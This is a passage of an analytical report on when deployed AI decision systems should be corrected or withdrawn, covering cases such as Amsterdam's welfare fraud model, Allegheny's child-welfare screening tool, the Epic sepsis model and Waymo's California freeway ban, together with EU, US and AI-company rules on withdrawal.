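| Flagged by the model | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to face a needless investigation, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. If the true rate of faulty applications differs between groups, adjusting a model to close one of these gaps will generally widen another. The city chose the measure in the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

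Engineers then tried to close the gap by changing how much weight each past case carried in training, so that faulty applications from people with non-Western nationalities counted for less and sound ones counted for more. The gap nearly disappeared on the old applications. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished *MIT Technology Review* investigation.

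The repaired model was biased again when the city tried it on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than others. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the share that proved justified barely changed.

Investigations probably increased because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of applications. If 7% of live applications deserved investigation and they differed from the training cases in no other way, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of only about 9%. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but that the reversed bias was harder to explain.

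### Why the evidence on Smart Check conflicts

The city gives a more favourable account of the pilot on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports says the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' selection, which left no current results to compare it with. According to the *MIT Technology Review* article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. If that person was the officer checking the flags, they had already seen the model's answer, so their view was not an unassisted baseline.

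The pilot was also too small to show whether the model was biased. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of all applicants. A 22% difference would mean about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large in nearly one pilot out of five. The city would have needed about 7,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. The project manager had wanted another 12 months of testing, which at the pilot's pace would have come close to that number.

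Amsterdam had measured the accuracy of the flags, but not whether the final decisions to grant or refuse benefits were correct. Its standard for the flags was also uncertain, because it relied on investigators' judgments that the city admitted were subjective. So the city had no figure for joint accuracy, even though it tested its system more thoroughly than most of the organisations in the two collections.

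Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 on the grounds that the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had called for an end to the project, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, had objected that the city could not rule out automating unequal treatment and had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk.

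After the pilot, the city went back to using caseworkers, who could not meet the standard of certainty either. The city's own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. One of the model's developers told the Pulitzer Center article's reporters that going back to caseworkers was "a bit like no decision". The city had promised a report on caseworkers' biases, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

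De Zwart's second objection is a stronger reason for stopping. If the model found no more faulty applications than caseworkers did, the city lost little by withdrawing it, and even a modest risk of discrimination could justify the decision. If the city's more favourable account is right, the city gave up a benefit that the alderman needed to weigh against that risk. The missing baseline therefore made both the evaluation and the decision harder.

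The Dutch Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who had worked on it, said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

### Allegheny County's call screeners

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has kept an AI system, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in use since August 2016. When someone reports possible child neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. The tool gives the screener a score from 1 to 20, based on records such as earlier welfare reports, criminal cases and use of public services. The current version estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

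A fault in the first version gave researchers an unusual chance to study overrides. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool calculated scores as though parts of a family's history did not exist. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with those screeners saw. Most were the same or nearly so, but the fault put some families on the wrong side of a threshold. If the score for predicted risk of removal was 18 or more, the tool recommended an investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report.

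Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even if overriding it required that approval. In the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, most participants did not notice that their AI was failing. The screeners had information that those participants lacked, because they had heard or read the caller's report and could look up many of the records that the score was supposed to summarise. A missing family history is also easier to notice than a plausible misjudgment.

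The study is good evidence that people can correct a faulty AI in real work, but it doesn't give s, the share of wrong answers that they corrected. The researchers counted a score as an error if it differed from the one the model should have produced, and that score could itself be wrong about the child. A screener who disagrees with a correct score also isn't always mistaken, because they might dismiss a report for a reason that the model was never meant to consider, such as a recent investigation.

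De-Arteaga and colleagues note that such faults are common and that organisations rarely disclose them. Allegheny repaired the queries. In December 2018 it introduced a second version of the tool, partly in response to an independent evaluation, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

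### What Allegheny measured before and after

The county later commissioned researchers at Stanford University to study the effects of the tool and the policies that came with it. They compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool existed with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. As a further check, they looked at reports of abuse, which Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate regardless of the score. The tool was unlikely to have caused changes that also appeared in those reports.

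According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), the share of reports that screeners sent for investigation rose by 2 percentage points. They chose investigation for more of the children whom the tool rated high-risk and fewer of those it rated low-risk, so the scores probably influenced their decisions.

There is less evidence that the choices were better. Investigators opened a case for services 20% less often, although they should have opened one more often if screeners were finding more of the children who needed help. The county attributes the fall to other policy changes, since the rate also fell by 18.4% for abuse reports, where screeners had no discretion. That explanation is reasonable, but it still leaves no evidence that the tool directed investigators to families in greater need.

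Other results are more favourable. Fewer children were the subject of another report within six months, except in the highest-risk group, while repeat reports rose among the abuse cases. Investigations also led to fewer removals from home, and this fall was statistically significant. The fall for abuse cases was smaller and could be due to chance, but that doesn't establish that the two falls differ. The later period included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the researchers could only partly adjust for it.

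The evidence on racial differences is mixed. The county summary estimates that the gap between Black and White children shrank by 92% for opened cases and disappeared for removals, but only the first result was statistically significant. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the earlier version of the tool and found that it did not significantly change disparities at the level they examined.

None of this measures joint accuracy. A removal reflects a decision by the agency and a judge, which may not have been right for the child. The selective labels problem also applies to the reports that screeners dismissed. The years before the tool give the evaluation something close to an unassisted baseline, but it has no result for the tool alone. The screeners' unaided performance may also have changed since 2016.

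Families can add little to this evidence. An Associated Press article republished by the Pulitzer Center reports that they aren't allowed to know their scores, so they can't point out mistakes behind them. But Allegheny County has published several evaluations and disclosed a serious fault, which makes its decision easier to examine than most. Its Department of Human Services still describes the tool as part of call screening on its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page.

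### Why Oregon dropped a similar tool

Oregon based its Safety at Screening Tool on Allegheny's and added statistical corrections for racial bias, according to the Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety at Screening Report*. As in Allegheny, hotline staff saw a risk score and decided whether to investigate. The state stopped using the tool at the end of June 2022.

In a statement reported in Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk* (2022), the department said that it had decided in 2021 to replace its screening process with Structured Decision Making, which uses information specific to the family. It said that it dropped the risk score because the new method could not incorporate a score derived from statewide data, and it denied any connection with recent press coverage of biased algorithms.

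Another possible explanation is outside pressure. Johnson and colleagues note that the decision came two weeks after an Associated Press investigation of child-welfare algorithms, and that US Senator Ron Wyden had contacted the department about racial bias. Wyden publicly welcomed the decision as a response to those concerns, according to PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*. Both explanations could be partly true. The department may have planned a new process in 2021 and decided to drop the tool only after the story appeared. Someone counting reasons could list Oregon under media coverage, political intervention or an internal decision, so the counts in such collections are uncertain.

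Neither explanation involves measured accuracy. Oregon would have had trouble measuring the tool's effect in any case, because it introduced the tool while centralising its hotlines and recruiting 70% new staff from outside child welfare. The Oregon Department of Human Services acknowledged in *Safety Along the Life of a Case* (2019) that it might be difficult to identify the effect of any single change. An office can avoid this problem by introducing the AI separately from other changes, or by giving it to some teams first and comparing them with the rest.

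Allegheny kept its tool, while Oregon dropped a similar one that had a similar role. The published reasons for the difference are about procedure, politics and institutional commitment, so they give other agencies little help in working out whether such a tool would improve their decisions.

### The Epic sepsis model

Outside measurement had a clearer effect on an AI for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, provided the model to several hundred US hospitals. The model calculated a risk score from a patient's record and could alert staff when the score was high, and doctors and nurses decided whether to treat.

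Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert level they studied, it flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 of the 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. This is a sensitivity of 33%, with about seven false alarms for every correct alert.

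These figures describe the AI alone. Clinicians also recognise sepsis without an alert, so the hospital's joint accuracy could be much higher. The most useful result for judging the model's contribution is that it flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. These are roughly the cases in which the AI was right and the clinicians were not, which Shi and colleagues call the opportunity. Even if staff had responded correctly to every alert, they would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each of these 183.

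A complete test would also have compared patients treated with and without the alerts, but this one was enough to show that the system produced many alerts and that their possible benefit was small. A hospital that can show this from old records has good reason to change the system before running a trial.

According to Johnson and colleagues, Epic overhauled the model after independent investigations revealed its flaws. The new version uses different inputs to predict a different target, and Epic recommends training it on each hospital's own data. The Michigan results are therefore out of date for a hospital using the new version in 2026. Local training may make the model more accurate, but a single outside study can no longer validate it for all hospitals, so each hospital has to test its own version with its own staff.

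### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, security staff correctly overruled an AI alert, but the system still failed. On 20 October 2025, software that scans security cameras for guns flagged a student holding a crisp packet. The principal wrote to families that the district's security staff had reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming there was no weapon. The principal had not realised that the alert was cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who asked the local precinct for support. Armed police handcuffed and searched the student.

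The decision that mattered, sending armed police to the student, was wrong, even though the case would be recorded as a success in an override log because a person had corrected a false alarm. Joint accuracy therefore has to be scored at that final step. The hybrid system includes the procedure for handling alerts, which here allowed the alert to reach the police by a route that the cancellation did not follow.

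Suppose a district's software raises 1,000 false alerts and reviewers correctly cancel 95% of them. If every cancellation takes effect, 50 false alerts lead to a police response. If one cancellation in 20 fails to reach the person who calls the police, about 48 more false alerts lead to a response, nearly doubling the total. Better software would reduce both numbers, but some cancellations would still not reach the caller. A more direct repair would be to require a reviewer to confirm each alert before anyone calls the police, though this could delay the response to a real gun.

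Omnilert, the company that makes the software, said its process had worked as intended, and the school superintendent also defended the system. A member of the county council called for a review of the procedures. The district would need more than one incident to decide whether to withdraw the software. It would need to know how many false alerts there had been, how many of them led to a police response, and how many real weapons the software had detected or missed. But the incident shows that a district can't estimate the harm from false alarms by testing the detector and its reviewers separately.

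### What never becomes a case report

A department can let a contract expire or switch off a score without telling anyone. Researchers who search news stories and public documents will usually miss these withdrawals, so the collections probably exaggerate the role of publicity. Redden and colleagues found critical media coverage in 24 of 61 cases, or 39%. If withdrawals with such coverage were five times as likely to be found as those without it, the true share would be about 11%. The factor of five is a guess, but the collections don't contain the information needed for a better one.

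Johnson and colleagues' definition covers only systems abandoned over harm, so it excludes cases where an organisation stopped using an accurate AI because it cost too much or because staff ignored it. The two collections also contain little about current language models, since the first stops in 2020 and the second at the start of 2024.

Public registers could fill some of the gaps, and Redden and colleagues recommend them. The Dutch register lists Smart Check among the algorithms no longer in use, so anyone can find it without relying on press coverage. But the entry still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate, and it omits the pilot's results and the city's reason for stopping. A more useful entry would give the error rates the organisation found, what it compared them with, and how the fallback has performed since.

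Successful systems are even less visible. Most of the 16 surviving algorithms in Johnson and colleagues' study were included because somebody campaigned against them, so they are a poor sample of the systems that organisations have kept. Researchers therefore can't tell how often hybrid systems fail, or whether a feature common among withdrawn systems, such as secrecy, is less common among those still in use. If an office audited its decisions every year, found that its staff did better with the AI than without it, and kept using it, the case would probably appear in neither collection.

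## Laws and official guidance on withdrawal

The EU, the US government and California have adopted rules on when someone must correct or stop an AI system since the two collections of abandoned systems ended. Depending on the rule, the trigger is a breach of legal requirements or a risk to people. Voluntary US guidance adds a further trigger, which is performance that doesn't match the system's intended use. None of these triggers is the same as low joint accuracy, so an organisation may be allowed to keep an AI that makes its decisions worse, or may have to stop one that improves them.

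### Withdrawal and recall in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems much like other products. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, policing and access to public services, and others are safety components of products such as medical devices. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it. If the invented office handled welfare applications in the EU, it would be a deployer and its software supplier would be the provider. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules and a code of practice.

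The AI Act defines withdrawal as any measure meant to keep an AI system that is still in the supply chain from being "made available on the market", according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A recall applies to systems that deployers already have, and is any measure meant to return them to the provider, take them out of service or disable them.

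So if an authority ordered only a withdrawal as the Act defines it, the supplier would have to stop selling the software, but the office could keep using its copy. Taking the AI out of the office would require a recall. For software that runs on the provider's servers, a recall could just mean switching off the office's access.

### Acceptable risk and human oversight

Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must reduce the system's risks until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall (wording reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy). The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. If the residual risk is still unacceptable, the provider may not put the system on the market,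 according to VDE, a German electrical engineering association.

The Act doesn't specify a level of acceptable risk. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes using established principles to interpret the term, including that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that principle, the office would have to consider the resources another check would require. If a second review of all 840 unflagged files caught 8 of the 12 misses, it would find one person in need for every 105 files reviewed. Someone would still have to decide whether that justifies the work.

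Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These provisions address whether people can correct the AI but don't require evidence that they do. Participants in the heart-sound experiment were free to reject every recommendation, and their joint accuracy still fell to 58.3%.

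### Duties to correct, suspend and report

*Article 20*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a provider to act immediately if it has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act. The provider must make the system comply, withdraw it from the market, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate", and inform deployers where applicable. If the provider learns that the system also presents a risk, it must investigate the causes and tell the authorities.

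A deployer must suspend use of a high-risk system and report the problem if it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk, as the Austrian regulator RTR explains in *Deployer obligations*. The deployer doesn't need to show that the provider broke a rule. The Act takes the meaning of "presenting a risk" from EU product law, where it covers a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable, given the product's purpose and normal conditions of use.

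Of the Act's provisions, this one best fits an organisation whose own monitoring has revealed a problem. But the Act's minimum period for keeping records may be too short for such monitoring. RTR notes that deployers must generally keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. The office's chart for misses could take a year to raise an alarm. If the office kept its logs for only six months, those from the first half of that year would be gone when it investigated.

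Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale so that they notice when one needs correcting. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, recommends that monitoring cover interactions with other AI systems, where relevant, but doesn't mention interactions with the people who use the system. The Commission could address those in its guidance on monitoring plans. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, that guidance is due by 2 September 2027 and replaces a planned binding template.

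Providers also have to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days of learning about them (Article 73). These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An incident can count even if the AI led to the harm only indirectly, such as when a person made the final decision. But the office's misses might never be reported, because no one can connect the harm to the AI without learning that the rejected applicant needed help.

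### Orders from authorities

National market surveillance authorities can also intervene. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority with sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk must check whether it complies with the Act. If the system doesn't comply, the authority must order the operator to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it within 15 working days, or sooner if other product law sets a shorter limit. "Operator" includes deployers, so the order could go to the office as well as its supplier.

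If the operator doesn't do enough, the authority must take provisional measures itself, such as banning the system from the national market or recalling it. These measures count as justified if neither the Commission nor another member state objects within three months. But the article sets no deadline for the initial evaluation, so a harmful system could stay in use while the authority evaluates it, unless the deployer suspends it.

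The European Commission's *Article 82* applies when an authority finds that a high-risk system meets every requirement but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must then require the operator to remove the risk. The article doesn't mention withdrawal or recall, but if the risk can't be mitigated, taking the system out of use may be the only way to comply.

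### When the EU rules take effect

Many of these duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most obligations for high-risk systems, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. These obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems in products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

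The postponement covers Articles 9, 14, 20 and 26. The articles on monitoring, incident reports and orders by authorities are in a different chapter. Most of the Act outside the postponed parts has applied since 2 August 2026 or earlier, according to the amended Article 113 in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But an authority can hardly penalise a system for breaching requirements that aren't yet in force, so until December 2027 its orders will probably have to be based on other parts of the Act, such as the list of prohibited practices.

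Article 111 also exempts most high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the obligations took effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, the 2024 text set this exemption to end on 2 August 2030.

This arrangement is poorly suited to drift. A private employer's recruitment AI may get worse because the applicants have changed or staff check its output less, neither of which is a change in design. The system could therefore stay exempt as it deteriorates, while a redesign to fix the problem could bring it under the Act. Other laws, such as those on discrimination, would still apply.

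### NIST's conditions for deactivation

The US framework from NIST is voluntary and applies to any kind of AI. Under MANAGE 1.1, an organisation is meant to determine whether a system achieves its intended purpose and whether development or deployment should go ahead. The accompanying playbook recommends formally weighing risks against benefits, and notes that AI may not be the right solution.

MANAGE 2.4 concerns systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. The organisation should have a way to bypass or deactivate such a system, and should decide in advance who is responsible for doing so. NIST gives five situations in which this may be necessary:

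- The system has reached the end of its life.
- Its risks exceed the organisation's tolerance.
- Adequate mitigation is beyond the organisation's capacity.
- The feasible mitigations would not meet legal or other standards.
- A risk is approaching and nobody can find or carry out a feasible mitigation in time.

Three of the five are about mitigation that is inadequate, unaffordable or too late, so an organisation has to look into possible repairs before it can tell whether those three apply.

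The playbook also notes that performance outside the intended use isn't always harmful. If the office had bought its AI to save time, and the AI slowed the work but reduced misses, it would fail at its purpose but still help applicants. NIST recommends preserving the evidence after a deactivation, looking for the root cause and setting criteria for bringing the system back. It is now updating the framework and plans to revise the playbook afterwards, so this guidance may change.

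### A deadline for US federal agencies

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), required US federal agencies to put minimum safeguards in place for their own "high-impact" AI within 365 days. An AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It can qualify even if a person oversees the decision.

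The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way to appeal. If a high-impact use lacks them, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The memorandum also directs agencies to stop using AI when it is impossible to mitigate the risks properly, and to have a plan for suspending AI that isn't "performing at an appropriate level", though it doesn't define that level.

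Small, short pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard if applying it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer has to review each waiver every year.

The deadline was 3 April 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported their responses in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and either retired four others or moved them back to a pre-deployment stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements. The State Department retired a high-impact pilot, though a spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing.

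Other agencies changed how they classified their systems. The Department of Energy, for example, reclassified two uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The new classification may be correct, since a general office assistant need not be a principal basis for any decision, but it did not change the software or its error rate. Five departments, including Homeland Security and Justice, had neither replied to FedScoop nor published an updated inventory.

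The deadline led to some withdrawals, but FedScoop's report doesn't link any of them to measured errors. Agencies had to check whether safeguards existed, which they could do without knowing how many decisions were wrong.

### California's bar on Waymo's freeway driving

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways. The restriction covers the company's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The withdrawal is partial, because the cars can still carry passengers on city streets.

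Two incidents prompted it. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said that cars had kept entering construction zones despite restrictions and corrective measures after similar incidents in May.

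Waymo then paused its freeway service in other states to "evaluate our performance", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

The DMV had only recently gained the power to act so selectively. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that until April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. In August 2023, when driverless cars from another company, Cruise, were blocking emergency vehicles, the DMV avoided a full ban by arranging for Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. In October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the DMV took away the permit amid claims that the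 company had misrepresented the crash. Under the new rules, the DMV can reduce a fleet, exclude certain roads, limit hours or require a test driver in the car. A regulator with these options can act earlier because it doesn't have to shut down the whole service.

### Fewer crashes overall, but a hazard on freeways

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo's figures show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This is consistent with the DMV's finding, because an average for all roads can hide a problem on one type of road.

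Suppose that human drivers on the same trips would have had 100 injury crashes, 5 of them on freeways. An 82% reduction leaves 18. If 8 of these happened on freeways, Waymo's cars would have 60% more freeway crashes than people, and the overall reduction would still be 82%. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's cars may well be safer than people on freeways too, but the overall figure isn't enough to tell.

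The 82% figure is also based only on crashes that have already happened. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing collided on Route 101, so that incident doesn't affect the figure. But even 20 such incursions without a collision would be compatible with a 14% chance of a collision each time, and the people at risk include construction workers on foot.

The company's figure is more relevant to what happens after the restriction. If passengers switch to human-driven cars, injuries could rise. If they take a Waymo along city streets, much of the benefit may remain. The DMV cited the hazard as its reason and didn't publish a comparison of these outcomes. Its decision is still easier to defend than a full ban would have been, because it left the city service alone and came after a repair that hadn't solved the problem.

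### How little people contribute to Waymo's driving

Waymo's cars have no driver on board. California's rules distinguish between a remote driver, who operates a car from elsewhere, and a remote assistant, who only gives the car information or advice when it can't handle a situation. On Interstate 280, a police officer, who was not part of the system, made the correction by swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

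Joint accuracy in such a system is close to the AI's accuracy on its own, so the case offers little evidence about how well people catch an AI's mistakes. Waymo has continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which gives people a much larger role.

Until this year, companies had to report every time a test driver took over from the software. The California DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it dropped this requirement because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Like an override rate, the count of takeovers combined necessary corrections with needless ones. Companies now report only takeovers that follow a system failure. The new count may leave out cases where a driver corrected a bad choice by software that was working normally, and an estimate of s would need those cases.

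### What each trigger would catch

| Rule | Who acts | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | Provider | Reason to think the system breaches the Act | Correct, withdraw from the market, disable or recall |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Reason to think it presents a risk | Suspend use and report |
| AI Act, Article 79 | Authority | A suspected risk and a confirmed breach | Order correction, market withdrawal or recall |
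| AI Act, Article 82 | Authority | A risk despite compliance | Order removal of the risk |
| NIST, MANAGE 2.4 | Any organisation (voluntary) | Performance or outcomes inconsistent with intended use | Bypass or deactivate |
| M-25-21 | US federal agency | Missing safeguards | Discontinue use |
| California's rules | DMV | A breach or an unreasonable risk | Restrict, suspend or revoke the permit |

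Suppose the office's AI still works as well as before, but staff dismiss more and more of its correct flags until misses reach 22 per 1,000, the office's threshold for withdrawal. The software still meets its specification, so the provider has no reason to act under Article 20. Article 26 would require the office to suspend the AI only if the office considered the extra misses unreasonable. A US agency could have every required safeguard in place and still face this problem. NIST's trigger would apply if the office had stated from the start that the AI's purpose was to keep the loss below that of staff working alone.

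A trigger based on non-compliance can also stop a good system. If an AI improved an agency's decisions but the agency had no adequate appeal process, M-25-21 would require the agency to stop using the AI unless it obtained a waiver. However, an inspector can check for non-compliance without knowing the right answer to any case. The trigger also pushes agencies to set up monitoring, which they need to notice the other kinds of failure.

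Some guidance treats a decline in performance as a reason to investigate before stopping use of a system. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H*, a non-binding guide for AI in US criminal justice, calls for a full reassessment if a system makes systematic errors or its performance worsens. It recommends shutting a system down immediately only if the system turns out to belong in a prohibited category.

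### Does any rule set a number or require joint accuracy?

None of these rules sets an error rate at which an organisation must stop using an AI system. The AI Act comes closest. ADVISORI's *Strategic risk control for AI systems under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 9 requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. But the provider chooses these, and they apply to development and testing before the system goes on the market. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles and two minutes for directing a fleet out of an emergency zone, but neither is a maximum error rate.

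A single legal minimum for accuracy would work badly. In the AI group of the MASAI breast-screening trial, 420 of 53,043 women had a cancer that appeared at screening or before the next round. Screening classified 98.4% of the women correctly, but a procedure that recalled nobody would have classified 99.2% correctly. A legal minimum of 99% would have prohibited the trial's procedure and allowed one that found no cancers. A law could instead require each organisation to set its own limits for misses and false alarms in advance and publish them.

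The rules also don't require anyone to measure joint accuracy. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to state the accuracy of the AI alone in the instructions for use. NIST suggests that organisations track their "human-AI teaming configurations", without specifying what to measure. In its toolkit, the ICO asks for a log of overrides, which can't show how many of the AI's errors people accepted.

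M-25-21 requires a comparison with something like the unassisted baseline. An agency's impact assessment must state the AI's expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes", and the agency must update the assessment periodically. But the agency may support the comparison with either specific metrics or qualitative analysis, so it could comply without counting wrong decisions.

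## How AI companies withdraw deployed models

Many organisations rent their AI from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which can change or remove the model at any time. The same model is used in thousands of hybrid systems. The developer can test the model alone and may see what people type into it. But it usually can't see the final decisions, the ground truth or how accurate the same people are without the AI, so it can't calculate joint accuracy for its customers.

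Suppose 100 offices like the invented one each use the same model for 1,000 cases. The loss is 192 at each of 90 offices, but 400 at each of the other ten, where staff handle the model's advice badly. The total is 21,280. If the developer withdrew the model from everyone, staff would work alone at a loss of 290 per office, and the total would rise to 29,000. If only those ten offices stopped using it, the total would fall to 20,180. The developer can't tell which ten unless the offices measure their own results.

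Developers are better placed to notice other dangers. If someone uses a model to plan a cyberattack, a welfare office using the same model won't notice, but the developer might through its monitoring. Companies' safety frameworks mostly cover dangers of this kind, and their thresholds for harm are high. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

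Ordinary decision errors rarely reach either level. If an update raised misses from 12 to 22 in each of 1,000 offices, 10,000 more people would go without help, but the developer would have no single incident to investigate.

### Anthropic dropped an explicit withdrawal clause

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has no clause requiring the company to withdraw a released model. Version 2.2, which applied until February 2026, required Anthropic to "de-deploy" a model and replace it with a less capable one if the model needed stronger safeguards that the company couldn't provide and temporary measures weren't enough.

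Anthropic removed this duty as part of a wider change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

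That argument applies more strongly to developing new models than to dealing with a fault in an old one. A developer that replaces a faulty release with its own previous version loses little advantage over competitors. But if the danger comes from the model's abilities, users may move to a rival model that is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, so withdrawing the model may not reduce the overall risk.

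Anthropic has kept some conditional commitments. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances too, though this doesn't oblige it to.

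The newer policy is stricter about disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of all its publicly deployed models and explain whether the models' benefits justify those risks. This gives the company a regular chance to reconsider models it has already released. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a model above the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

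### OpenAI requires a review

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs sufficient safeguards before release. If OpenAI later finds reasonable evidence that the safeguards aren't working, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group can consider an urgent case quickly, but the company's leadership makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. This process could lead OpenAI to withdraw a model, but the framework doesn't require withdrawal.

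Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a model with unacceptable residual risk unless further mitigations reduce that risk. The company also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that reasoning. Those conditions could serve as preset withdrawal criteria. However, for models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI's specified response is to reassess the risk and update its report on the model as appropriate. Its incident teams can also act to contain harm, but the framework doesn't specify when that should include withdrawing a model.

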